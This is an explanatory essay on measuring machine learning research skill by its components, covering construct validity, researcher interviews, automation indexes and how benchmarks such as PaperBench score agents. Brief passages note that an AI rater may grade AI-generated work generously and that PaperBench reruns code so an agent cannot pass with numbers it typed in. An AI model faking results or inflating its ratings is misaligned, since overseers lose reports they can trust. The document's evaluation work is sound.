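# Measuring machine learning research skill by its component abilities

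## Research skill and what it means to measure its parts

Machine learning research is the study of how to build, train and understand programs that learn from data. Most of it is experimental. Someone has an idea for improving a model, or a guess about why a model behaves as it does, and runs code to test it. People in the field call someone a good researcher, as though research skill were a single quality, yet they also say that a colleague has good ideas but can't debug, or writes excellent code but works on dull questions. Anyone who wants to measure the skill has to decide whether to treat it as one ability or several, because that determines what to test.

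The same problem comes up with AI agents, which are language models with tools and software that let them act over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and reading the output. An agent that designs good experiments but codes them badly can get the same overall score as one that is mediocre at everything, even though the two need different remedies.

### A small project, from question to report

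A language model learns from a large amount of web text, much of which is junk. One person could test in a few weeks whether filtering out the junk before training gives a better model.

The project starts with ideation, when somebody has to think of the filter in a form that an experiment could prove wrong. Prioritization means deciding that this question deserves the next three weeks and the computing budget more than the other five on the list, and, halfway through, that it still does. Several components involve what researchers call research taste, which is judgment about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and what their results mean.

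Experimental design turns the question into a comparison with a baseline, or reference result, which here comes from a model of the same size trained on unfiltered text. Filtering leaves less text, so either the filtered model trains on fewer words, or it reads some of them twice, or the researcher collects more text to begin with, and each choice slightly changes what the comparison measures. Training also involves chance, in the model's starting values and in the order of the documents, both of which are set by a number called the random seed. Two runs that differ only in the seed get different scores, so the design needs several seeds on each side before a small gap means much. If the filter has two parts, say a rule that removes duplicates and a classifier that scores quality, the design also needs an ablation, which is a run without one of the parts, to see how much that part contributed.

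Implementation is writing the filter and the training code. Debugging is finding out why the code doesn't do what its author thinks it does. This is harder in machine learning than in most programming because broken training code often runs to the end and produces a plausible model. Analysis is working out what conclusions the results justify, including whether the gap is bigger than the spread between seeds and whether it shows up on every test or only one. Communication is writing up the work so that others can rely on it and repeat it.

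Now suppose one line of the data-loading code points both sets of runs at the same unfiltered files. The models meant to train on filtered data score the same as the baseline, and the researcher reports that filtering doesn't help.

The immediate failure was in implementation, but everyone writes bugs like this, and other skills could have helped catch it. A better debugger would have opened a batch of the training data and read it. A better designer would have added a control run with a filter so drastic that it had to change the score, and the lack of any change would have exposed the fault. A better analyst might have wondered why the two sets of training curves looked so alike. Prioritization was also partly at fault if the last of the budget went on a fourth seed when an hour of checking would have done more good. So was communication, since the runs supported "no difference seen in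 this setup" and the report claimed more. A grader who saw only the outcome would conclude that the idea was the problem, although it was the only part not at fault.

A complete log of the work would narrow this down but not settle it, because the grader would still have to decide where debugging stops and analysis begins.

### What would show that a test measures a skill

Psychologists have long had to measure qualities that can't be measured directly, such as anxiety and intelligence. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and mentioned the ability to plan experiments in passing as an example. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that a language model's capability is a construct in the same sense,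 because nobody can measure it directly, as one would a person's height.

Construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the intended quality, or construct. Cronbach and Meehl thought the question of construct validity arises whenever no available measure is entirely adequate to define that quality, which is surely true of research ability. They treated content and predictive validity as separate types, and Campbell and Fiske (1959) added convergent and discriminant validity in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick combined all of these into one judgment about what a score means. It is most useful here to treat content, predictive, convergent and discriminant validity as four kinds of evidence for the same claim.

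**Content evidence** concerns whether the test samples the work. Test builders gather it by defining the universe of tasks and then sampling from it systematically. For research, that universe might be every decision in a few hundred real projects, and a test made up entirely of coding tasks would cover only a small part of it. Builders of AI tests have often sampled tasks carelessly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their items solely from datasets that were readily available.

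**Convergent evidence** is agreement between different tests of the same skill. Suppose thirty agents take two debugging tests, one with multiple-choice questions about faulty code and one with a real training run that goes wrong without raising an error. If both tests measure debugging, they should rank the agents in much the same order. The formats must differ because, for Campbell and Fiske, validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible, and agreement between nearly identical tests shows only reliability.

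**Discriminant evidence** shows that tests of different skills agree less than tests of the same skill do. Campbell and Fiske reasoned that every test score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it, so a multiple-choice debugging test measures skill at multiple choice as well as debugging. To separate the two, an evaluator has to measure at least two skills by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a multiple-choice test of experimental design correlates 0.30 with a design test in which agents write out a full plan, and 0.65 with the multiple-choice debugging test. The evaluator has then mostly measured skill at multiple choice.

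Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1936 study of an American test of "social intelligence". Three of its subtests correlated 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31 with one another. Each correlated more strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the subtest in the same format from a test of general mental alertness. The data therefore provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

AI benchmarks show a similar pattern. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 benchmarks for the main comparisons. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks with different labels often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks with the same label. They also predicted held-out answers on pairs of benchmarks, giving each model either a single ability or a separate ability for each benchmark. Separate abilities barely improved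 the predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the gain was 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. In a regression over pairs of benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similarity about twice as strongly as a shared concept.

It is not clear how much this bears on research skill. Desai and colleagues left out every task with more than one turn, so nothing in their set resembles a project, and they did not first subtract the tendency of strong models to do well at everything. Their method can detect separate abilities where they exist. For example, when they compared benchmarks of refusing harmful requests with benchmarks of refusing too much, treating the two as separate abilities gained 0.062. Even so, anyone who labels one test "experimental design" and another "analysis" should expect to have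 to prove that the tests measure different abilities.

**Predictive evidence** shows whether a score predicts something that matters later, which for a research test would be the quality of the research the person or agent goes on to produce. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer may not care at all whether a worker can manipulate blocks, so long as the block test predicts how well the worker does the job. But the measure of later performance may be no better than the test. Paper acceptance, for example, depends on reviewers, fashion and luck. Cronbach and Meehl were not troubled by this, because a poor measure can still help people start developing a better one. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and they now trust thermometers over touch.

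Different kinds of evidence can disagree. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied twelve benchmarks, four of them built to stand in for paid professional work. Those four did not form a distinct group in the correlations. However, with linear methods, describing each system by several abilities predicted its held-out scores on the four better than a single index did. With tree-based methods, the single index predicted better. Both comparisons involved predicting one benchmark from others, which is much easier than predicting research performance.

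### Two ways for a test to go wrong

Messick described two threats to construct validity and thought both operate in every assessment. A test can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, and it can also measure something unrelated to it.

If a research test supplies the question, the baseline and the metric, and the agent only has to improve the score, the test is too narrow to measure research skill as a whole. It leaves out ideation and most of the design, though it may be an excellent test of implementation.

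Factors unrelated to the skill being measured can lower or raise scores. An agent with a sound experimental plan might lose marks for putting it in the wrong file format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required specific output formats, which can themselves cause models to make errors. They recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries. Scores can also be too high if the agent already knows the answer from a published paper or earns the marks in some other way that doesn't require the skill. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) state more generally that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success on the test required that capability.

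Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on the construct being measured. Messick's example is skill at communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader ability that American maths teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, clear writing is part of research ability but not of experimental design, so the same graded report can be a valid measure of research ability and a contaminated measure of experimental design.

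### One ability, or a sum

So far "research ability" has meant whatever lies behind the scores. There are two quite different things it could be.

Research skill could be a cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a set of mediocre thermometers, whose readings rise and fall together because one real quantity, temperature, drives them all. Research skill could also be an index, like an economic index, which summarizes a complicated situation without causing any of it.

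If research ability is a common cause of performance in debugging, design and analysis, tests of these skills all measure the same thing, and dropping one loses only a little precision. If it is an index built from those skills, dropping debugging changes what "research ability" means, and somebody has to choose whether communication counts for a tenth of the total or a third. The parts of an index also needn't correlate. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five distinct signs and works just as well if they are uncorrelated. Without a common cause, treating research ability as one thing is a decision about how to combine scores rather than a discovery.

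If scores on all seven components rise together, correlations alone can't show why. One ability may drive them all, every test may require reading code, or the skills may strengthen each other as they develop, so that people who debug a lot learn to design experiments that are easier to debug. Van der Maas and colleagues show that a simple model of this mutual influence, in which all the skills affect each other equally, implies exactly the same pattern of covariances as a model with a single common cause. Factor analysis, the usual statistical tool for finding a few dimensions behind many scores, would return one factor in both cases.

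This is why the evaluator needs a theory before collecting data. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every AI evaluation assumes a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. An evaluator who reports average accuracy assumes that a score equals true ability plus random error, and that all questions are equally informative. The assumption of random error is doubtful for language models, because their results shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context.

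Other theories break ability into skills. In one family, each question has a list of required skills. Someone who has them all answers correctly with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a slip; someone who lacks any of them answers correctly with probability *g*, the chance of a lucky guess. In a variant, having any one of the listed skills is enough. In the filter project, if success needed every skill, the null result shows that at least one was missing but not which one, and only other tasks with different lists could narrow it down. If reading the raw data or suspecting the training curves would each have been enough to catch the bug, then missing it is evidence that both skills were missing.

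Jo and Wilson interpreted the same answers using several theories of which skills each task requires. The answers came from seven open models on eight short language tasks. Under a theory that left out world knowledge, poor results at recommending films could only mean poor social reasoning. When they added world knowledge as another possible cause, the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly, even though the answers were the same. The models were small, the tasks were puzzles, and Jo and Wilson chose the skills for each task themselves, so the study shows only that the same poor results can be attributed to different skills, which was the problem with the null result.

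They also address the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools, and that a crude average is good enough if it tracks what developers care about. Such an average is probably good enough for picking the better of two versions of a model, but it doesn't support the claim that an agent is weak at experimental design in particular.

### Getting at one component

Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of benchmarks defined what they measure as a composite of several elements, and they advise measuring each element separately. Evaluators have three main ways to measure elements separately.

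The most direct way to measure a component is to isolate it. For example, an evaluator can plant one bug in a training script and ask the agent to find it. The idea, the design and the budget are all fixed, so there is little doubt that the result reflects debugging skill, and the evaluator can run hundreds of such tests cheaply. But in the filter project, nobody announced that there was a bug. Noticing it was most of the difficulty, and this kind of test removes that difficulty.

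Alternatively, the evaluator can let the agent carry out a whole project and score the plan, code, analysis and report separately. This still tests what the agent notices, but one stage can affect the score for another. In the filter project, the analyst received results from two sets of runs on identical data, so even flawless statistics would have found no difference. Agents that never get their code to run produce no analysis to grade, so the analysis scores describe only the better programmers. A grader who has read the whole project may also let a general impression influence every mark, which psychologists call the halo effect. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1920 study in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices.

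The remaining approach is to swap one component and hold the rest fixed. An evaluator can give the same implementer ideas from two sources, or give two implementers the same experimental plan, and compare the finished results. This is an ablation of the research process instead of a model, and it comes closest to measuring how much a component contributes to the outcome. But the measured contribution depends on the other components. If the best and worst ideas are each paired with a programmer whose code always loads the unfiltered files, both will yield the same null result, and an evaluator could conclude that ideas don't matter. To guard against this, the evaluator has to repeat the swap with strong and weak partners, and each repetition requires another whole project.

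## Interviews and usage records of how researchers spend their time

To sample research work fairly, a test builder first has to know what the work consists of, and the obvious way to find out is to ask researchers. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities open-ended questions. Owen, who works for Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, mainly wanted to learn which parts of AI research and development (R&D) machines might take over, and the researchers had to describe their jobs to answer.

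*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), the full account of the interviews, sorted the interviewees' descriptions into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. These areas include most of the filter project's components but divide them differently. Owen put writing code and debugging under "designing experiments", and experiment plans and prioritization under "creating hypotheses". In the filter project, design meant planning the comparison, and coding was a separate skill. Two tests labelled "experimental design" could therefore have almost no content in common.

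Six of the eight researchers interviewed stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that these take little time compared with implementing the ideas. All eight said that engineering and debugging were important and could take a great deal of time, even for senior people who had taken on planning and management. Owen gave no figure for planning because it overlaps with design and reading other work.

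A few participants did give figures for engineering. Owen showed them an exercise from an AI test then under development, in which the agent has to replace one mechanism in a language model's code with a variant that needs less compute, then train the model further and evaluate it. One participant said that a model able to do this kind of work would automate 60% of their time, and remembered spending at least a month on variants of that mechanism. Another estimated the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". The two may have had different jobs or understood "this kind of work" differently, but eight participants are too few to tell which.

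A third participant guessed that debugging took about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the first failure as debugging. The estimate depends heavily on that definition. Owen's example of debugging was a fault with an explicit error message, and one participant objected that code that runs without errors but gives wrong results is much harder to fix. That kind of bug ruined the filter project. A single total for "debugging hours" would include both kinds.

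The picture is also two years old, which is a long time in this field. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* that from 2023 to 2025 its staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code and copied the output into their work. Agents later began to edit whole files. By mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude was producing so much code at Anthropic that human review had become the constraint. Owen's six areas are probably less out of date than the impression of how researchers spend their time.

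### Two other sets of interviews

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each person to think of a past project that had lasted at least a month, and then to imagine that the company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would multiply the available thinking by 900. They then asked what would still have held the project back.

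Most of the five answered that it would be the time experiments take to run. They said that coding time usually limits small experiments, while computing power limits large ones, where bugs take up less time because researchers have often tried the code at a smaller scale first. This fits Owen's finding if his participants were thinking mostly of their own working hours, since a training run that holds up a project for a week may need only an hour of anyone's attention.

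Forethought's interviewees also pointed out that "bug" can have a very broad meaning. A researcher might be confused about a question, build an experiment to answer it, and realize from the results that the question was misguided. If that counts as a bug, then some of the time people remember as debugging resulted from poor ideation.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) had a larger sample in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They asked what automated AI research would look like and what risks it would bring, so the answers contain beliefs about research skill but very little about how researchers spend their time.

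Seventeen participants described a path on which AI systems first get better at programming, then become more autonomous, and eventually make scientific discoveries. A scientist at a leading company said that a model really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". If so, implementation makes up most of research ability. That is hard to reconcile with the six people who told Owen how much planning matters. Interviews can't settle the disagreement, because both groups were reporting impressions of different generations of AI.

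The results also depend on who agreed to talk. Field and colleagues found seven of their participants by searching the literature for terms such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and referrals. They approached critics too, but people uninterested in the subject were unlikely to end up in the sample. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who may know more about the latest systems and have more invested in them. Claude sorted the transcripts into positions for the charts, which is another possible source of error. Forethought recruited its five participants through existing professional networks, and says that their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

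### Why a task's share of time is not its importance

In summarizing the interviews, Owen described high-level planning as taking relatively little time but being crucial to a project's productivity. The hours spent on a task don't measure its importance, since a short task can determine whether all the longer ones were worth doing.

Suppose the filter project takes fifteen working days: one to choose the question, ten to code and debug, and four for everything else. A tool that wrote perfect code instantly would cut the project to five days. The hours are therefore a reasonable guide to what to speed up if the aim is to finish sooner, although the work that nobody has automated limits the total gain. But if the question is bad, the other fourteen days produce nothing useful, and a better question might have taken no longer to choose.

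How much skill at choosing experiments matters depends on how much experiments differ in value. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that their value probably follows a power law, with a few experiments worth far more than all the rest. In that case, someone who picks slightly better experiments could be worth several people who code slightly faster. Another interviewee agreed that picking experiments is a crucial skill, but said that many people already excel at it and that noise in experimental data limits how good anyone can get. If the second interviewee is right, differences in this skill do little to explain why some experienced researchers achieve more than others. We would then learn little from testing experienced researchers on it, but we might still learn a lot from testing AI agents, which could be far below the limit set by noise.

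The time a person spends on a task also depends on their skill, so someone who is bad at debugging spends more of the week on it. The participant who guessed 70% might have had an unusually buggy codebase, been a slow debugger, or been working with 2024 tools. Better tools reduce the share of time spent on coding but don't make coding errors less harmful.

Weighting a test's components by the hours researchers spend on them would give most of the marks to coding and debugging. That makes sense for estimating how much working time an agent might save, although one of Owen's participants cautioned that the effect of automation varies so much between research tasks that it could be much larger or smaller than the hours suggest. Using the same weights to measure research ability would assume that the parts of the job that take the most time matter most, which none of the interviews support.

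### A list of tasks, and a scale for automation

Six broad areas are too few to track which parts of the job AI can do. Economists who study automation usually get their list of tasks from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has fifteen tasks. The first is to analyse problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Nearly everything an AI researcher does would fit that description, and O\*NET has nothing more detailed.

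Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Denain, Kwon and Ho, is a first attempt at a finer breakdown of this work. They drew on earlier literature and their own brainstorming to list more than sixty tasks that people do at leading AI companies. They grouped the tasks into six categories matching parts of the research cycle, and specified the inputs and outputs of each category.

The fourth category, "Run", covers carrying out training runs and making AI systems available to the public. Its input might be a benchmark and the software needed to run it, and its output a set of final results. Its three subcategories are keeping large clusters of computers healthy and busy, keeping the service that users see fast and reliable, and monitoring runs. Monitoring runs means watching training and evaluation in progress, catching problems as they appear, and getting the run back to a healthy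 state. The individual tasks are one level below these subcategories.

Denain, Kwon and Ho then rated how far they think current AI automates each task.

| Rating | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All of it |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work, and review everything |
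| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

For monitoring a training run, a score of 2 might mean that the AI summarizes the logs each morning and a person decides what to do. A score of 4 might mean that the AI notices a fault, restarts the run from an earlier checkpoint and asks a person to approve the fix.

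Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and suggests internal benchmarks as one way to improve on them. The boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" depends on how closely a human directs the AI, and two raters could easily disagree on this. Each rating also applies to a task in general, although an AI might lead the monitoring of a small, familiar run and be of little help with the largest one a company has attempted.

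The list can't be read as a list of skills either. Its makers split a task whenever its parts might be automated at very different times, and they split more finely where research taste is involved because people disagree about it. That rule is sensible for tracking automation, but a single task can still require several skills. Monitoring one run, for example, can require debugging to find the fault, analysis to read the training curve, and prioritization to decide whether the run is worth saving. The number of parts also depends on the purpose of the division. *ARE-bench* (2026), which has a different purpose, divides the work that researchers ask of agents into 33 requirements and 207 sub-requirements.

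Some tasks on the list may also disappear when research is automated. People write memos summarizing their results for colleagues, but Denain, Kwon and Ho note that AI systems may have other ways to share results with each other.

### Anthropic's automation index

One use Epoch AI proposed for the list was classifying records of AI use inside companies. Three months later, in September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal documents and rated its AI research and development on Epoch AI's scale. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. (Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.) More than 90% of the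 work had reached "collaborates" or higher, and none had reached "autonomous".

Unlike interviews, an index built from records doesn't rely on people's memories. It can also cover a whole company, and Anthropic can repeat it every few months. However, it measures only how much of the work Claude leads, not how good the work is or how long people spend on the rest.

Anthropic's own models rated the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of any standard method. A consistently slightly generous rater wouldn't by itself create a rise between February and August, but it could make the rise look steeper. If much of the work sits just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a modest improvement moves a lot of it over the line at once, and a slightly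 generous rater moves more. The headline figure would then rise sharply even though researchers' daily work changed only gradually.

The percentage of work an AI leads also depends on how one measures work. Suppose Claude leads 26 routine evaluations while people make 74 decisions about how to train the next model. Claude leads 26% of the work by number of items. Its share could be 5% or 50% by hours, and might be close to zero by consequences.

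Records also have gaps. An agent's work leaves a trace at almost every step, but two people may decide to drop a project over coffee without leaving any record. An index built from documents could give too much weight to what agents do and too little to human judgment. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It sells Claude, and its chief executive has called for the industry to pace AI development, an argument that fast automation makes more urgent. But a high figure might also attract regulation, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic would benefit more from a high figure or a low one.

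METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the results it cited from a survey of how staff used its models were little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way they were framed. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. To estimate how much AI helps them, researchers have to compare their actual week with how it would have gone without AI, which is harder than remembering how long something took.

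METR itself later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate, published in November, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work if that quarter excludes the most important contributions. McCandlish is not a neutral source, and he accepts that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

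### Recording the work as it happens

Owen (2024) described measuring how long people spend on each task as the natural next step. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes this measurement among fourteen metrics for tracking automation and its effects. Five of the metrics come from experiments, such as scores on research benchmarks. Two come from surveys of staff about productivity and AI's role in high-stakes decisions. The rest draw on a company's records, including headcount, how it divides its computing power, and the number of defects found in AI-generated work.

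Chan and colleagues argue that the metrics are most useful in combination. For example, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions and its output also shows more defects, that is more worrying than either change alone. To measure time use, they want software that automatically records how researchers divide their days between activities, which would avoid errors of memory. They list developing that software and addressing the privacy problems it raises as future work.

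Even good software would struggle to distinguish some of the activities that matter here, because they look the same on screen. A researcher who stares at a training curve for twenty minutes might be debugging, analysing a result, or deciding whether to give up.

*Dr. Claw* (2026), which presents an AI workspace for research, includes a study of seven people with AI PhD backgrounds. As they used the workspace, it logged when the ideation, experiment and publication stages each began and ended, and how often they switched. For comparison, the same people estimated from memory how long recent work had taken them without AI or with ordinary chatbots. These estimates covered only tasks from the past month and used the same definitions of the stages.

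The method of timing changed along with the tools, so if people tend to remember work as longer than it was, the workspace will seem to save time even if it saves none. The experiment stage also combined setup, data processing and analysis, and left out the time models spent running. Those choices are reasonable for comparing tools, but they hide the division between implementation and analysis, as well as the waiting that Forethought's interviewees thought so important.

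Direct observation avoids the memory problem but changes the work. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), twelve applied AI researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to turn an idea into an empirical paper. A silent observer in each team recorded whether they accepted, changed or rejected the AI's output. Participants found AI useful for reviewing literature, refining ideas and carrying out plans they had already specified, but said its output was hard to check and combine before the deadline. The organizers set a hard cutoff for each stage, so the study can't show how people would have divided the time themselves. The 100-minute limit would also leave little time for the failed runs and rethinking that take up much of a normal project.

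AI agents are much easier to follow because they leave a log. *Transect* (2026) traces how one agent moved between activities during a long research run. The agent cycled through building benchmarks, evaluating models, running ablations and trying to falsify its results, and it also alternated between writing the manuscript and reviewing it. Real work evidently doesn't go through the stages once in order, which makes it hard to assign a stage score to any one stretch of the run. But the analysis counts transitions, not how long each activity lasted, and leaves out engineering that was not specific to the research, so it provides little evidence about the coding and debugging that dominated the human interviews. The setup may also have encouraged the agent to keep revising its manuscript.

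Agents also create new work for people. In interviews for *Atlas* (2026), twelve researchers and research engineers from AI and several other fields described working with coding agents every day or almost every day. One had runs of thirty minutes to four hours and needed one to two hours to make sense of each. Another needed up to three hours to make sense of runs that took one to four hours. None of Owen's six areas fully covers this work, because it combines debugging, analysis and studying somebody else's work.

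The people interviewed for *Atlas* also said that their written plans left many choices to the agent, including which directions to pursue and which hypotheses to put first. Someone reading the log could find and grade those choices. But the researcher may have decided to start that run rather than another while walking to work, when no software was recording.

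## Benchmark contents compared with the stages of research

A benchmark may not measure the research skills its makers say it does. Kenney (2024), in *ML Research Benchmark*, gave agents seven competition tasks from machine learning conferences and listed the "primary skills tested" by each. In one task, the agent trains a language model from scratch on about 10 million words. The listed skills include designing an architecture suited to small-scale training, but the only score is the finished model's accuracy on a test of linguistic knowledge. An agent that copied a standard architecture and tuned it well could therefore outscore one that designed its own. The models Kenney tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are out of date, but many newer benchmarks also score only the final result.

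A content analysis compares a test's tasks, rather than their labels, with the work they stand for. It can show that a test leaves out a skill, but not that the test measures the skills it includes.

### A rule for coding a benchmark

For each of the seven components in the filter project, a coder asks what the benchmark's makers did with it. There are four possible answers:

- S (supplied): the agent receives this part of the work ready-made.
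- U (unscored): the agent has to do it, but no mark depends on how well.
- F (final result): doing it badly can lower the score, but only through a result that other components also affect.
- M (own marks): graders award separate marks for it.

A dash means the task doesn't call for the component. Two codes together mean the makers supply part of the component and leave the rest to the agent. Choosing the research problem counts as prioritization, and thinking of a method or hypothesis counts as ideation.

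*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) is a typical case, with 20 tasks taken from published machine learning papers. In one, the agent has to build a system that solves maths word problems. It gets a description of the problem, training data, test questions without answers, the scoring script, and 24 hours on one GPU. It gets no starting code and no information about the method behind the best published score. At the end, it submits a file of predicted answers.

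Ideation is F because the agent has to think of an approach, and a poor one lowers its accuracy. Prioritization is S/F because Lupidi and colleagues chose the problem but the agent decides how to spend the 24 hours. Design is also S/F because the data and metric are fixed but the agent plans its own trials. Implementation, debugging and analysis are each F because they affect only the accuracy. Communication gets a dash because nobody reads anything except the predictions.

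Lupidi and colleagues also report how often each agent submitted a valid solution. This is close to a score for implementation, but it doesn't earn an M because a submission can fail due to the wrong file format as well as a bug.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate 20 papers from a 2024 conference without looking at the original code. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, writes all the code, and provides a script that should reproduce the results. With help from an author of each paper, Starace and colleagues divided the replications into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements of three types. A "Code Development" requirement is met if the source code appears to implement something correctly, an "Execution" requirement if a given step ran, and a "Result Match" requirement if the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

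The paper supplies the idea, most of the design and the conclusions, so ideation, design and analysis are S. Implementation is M because the Code Development requirements give marks for writing the right code. Debugging is F because an agent can lose Execution or Result Match marks through a bug, but also by running out of time. The requirements are weighted, so an agent gains by doing the most important experiments first, which makes prioritization S/F. None of the three requirement types rewards clear writing.

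### Ten benchmarks

Three of the other benchmarks date from 2024, and their codes here are based on descriptions in later papers. MLE-bench has 75 competitions from Kaggle, a data-science contest website. According to *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), the agent gets a competition description, a dataset and a way to validate its work, and MLE-bench compares its predictions with the human leaderboard. RE-Bench has seven open-ended research-engineering tasks, most with a scoring function that measures performance exactly. CORE-Bench gives the agent a paper's own code and asks it to reproduce the results.

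*PostTrainBench* (2026) covers post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The agent gets a raw model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one GPU. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), the agent has to find data, choose a training recipe, train the model and iterate. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 140 tasks in which the agent must invent a better version of one part of a machine learning system, such as the training objective. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) gives the agent a broad question from a published study, withholds the experimental design and conclusions, and scores whether the agent rediscovers the main finding. AstaBench has more than 2,400 problems in four areas of research assistance.

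| Benchmark | Ideation | Prioritization | Design | Implementation | Debugging | Analysis | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | F | S/F | S/F | F | F | F | – |
| RE-Bench | F | S/F | S/F | F | F | F | – |
| AIRS-Bench | F | S/F | S/F | F | F | F | – |
| PostTrainBench | F | S/F | S/F | F | F | F | – |
| MLS-Bench | F | S/F | S | F | F | F | – |
| FIRE-Bench | S | S/F | F | F | F | F | U |
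| CORE-Bench | S | S | S | S | F | S/F | – |
| PaperBench | S | S/F | S | M | F | S | – |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | S | S/F | S | M | – | S | – |
| AstaBench | varies | varies | varies | varies | varies | varies | varies |

AstaBench has no single set of codes because each test in the suite has its own metric. *ARE-bench* describes the suite as covering every stage from literature survey to writing. This is true of the suite as a whole, but a single test may need only one stage.

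In the other nine rows, only the two versions of PaperBench score a component separately, and that component is implementation. These are well-known benchmarks rather than a random sample, and some others, such as MLR-Bench, score each stage. But *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), which reviews this literature, also finds that most benchmarks score a single stage with reference inputs, a single experiment, or the final product of a run.

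A second coder would probably change a few cells. For example, PaperBench's analysis cell could be F, because an agent that can interpret its own output is more likely to notice a failed replication. Lupidi and colleagues coded 14 other benchmarks more simply, using a tick or a cross to show whether each one assesses hypothesis generation, implementation, experimentation and analysis. Twelve got a tick for implementation and seven for hypothesis generation. MLE-bench got all four ticks, although they all depend on one competition result. CORE-Bench got a tick for implementation, even though the agent starts with the paper's code. Their table has no column for prioritization or communication.

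### How benchmarks check code

The simplest way to check a program is to run it on a known input and compare the output with the right answer. *InquiTree* (2026) gives ScienceAgentBench and SciCode as examples of benchmarks that rely on running code against test cases. It also notes that such benchmarks usually fix the scientific goal in advance, which makes the agent "a technician rather than an autonomous investigator".

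The next check is whether a whole experiment runs. Starace and colleagues copy each submission to a clean machine and run the agent's script there, so an agent can't earn marks for numbers it typed into a file rather than computed. A submission without this script scores zero on every Execution and Result Match requirement.

A third approach ignores the code and measures the resulting model on data that the agent couldn't use for training. *FML-bench* (2026), for example, picks the version that did best in validation and runs it once on a held-out test. This catches any error that makes the model worse, but doesn't show where the error is.

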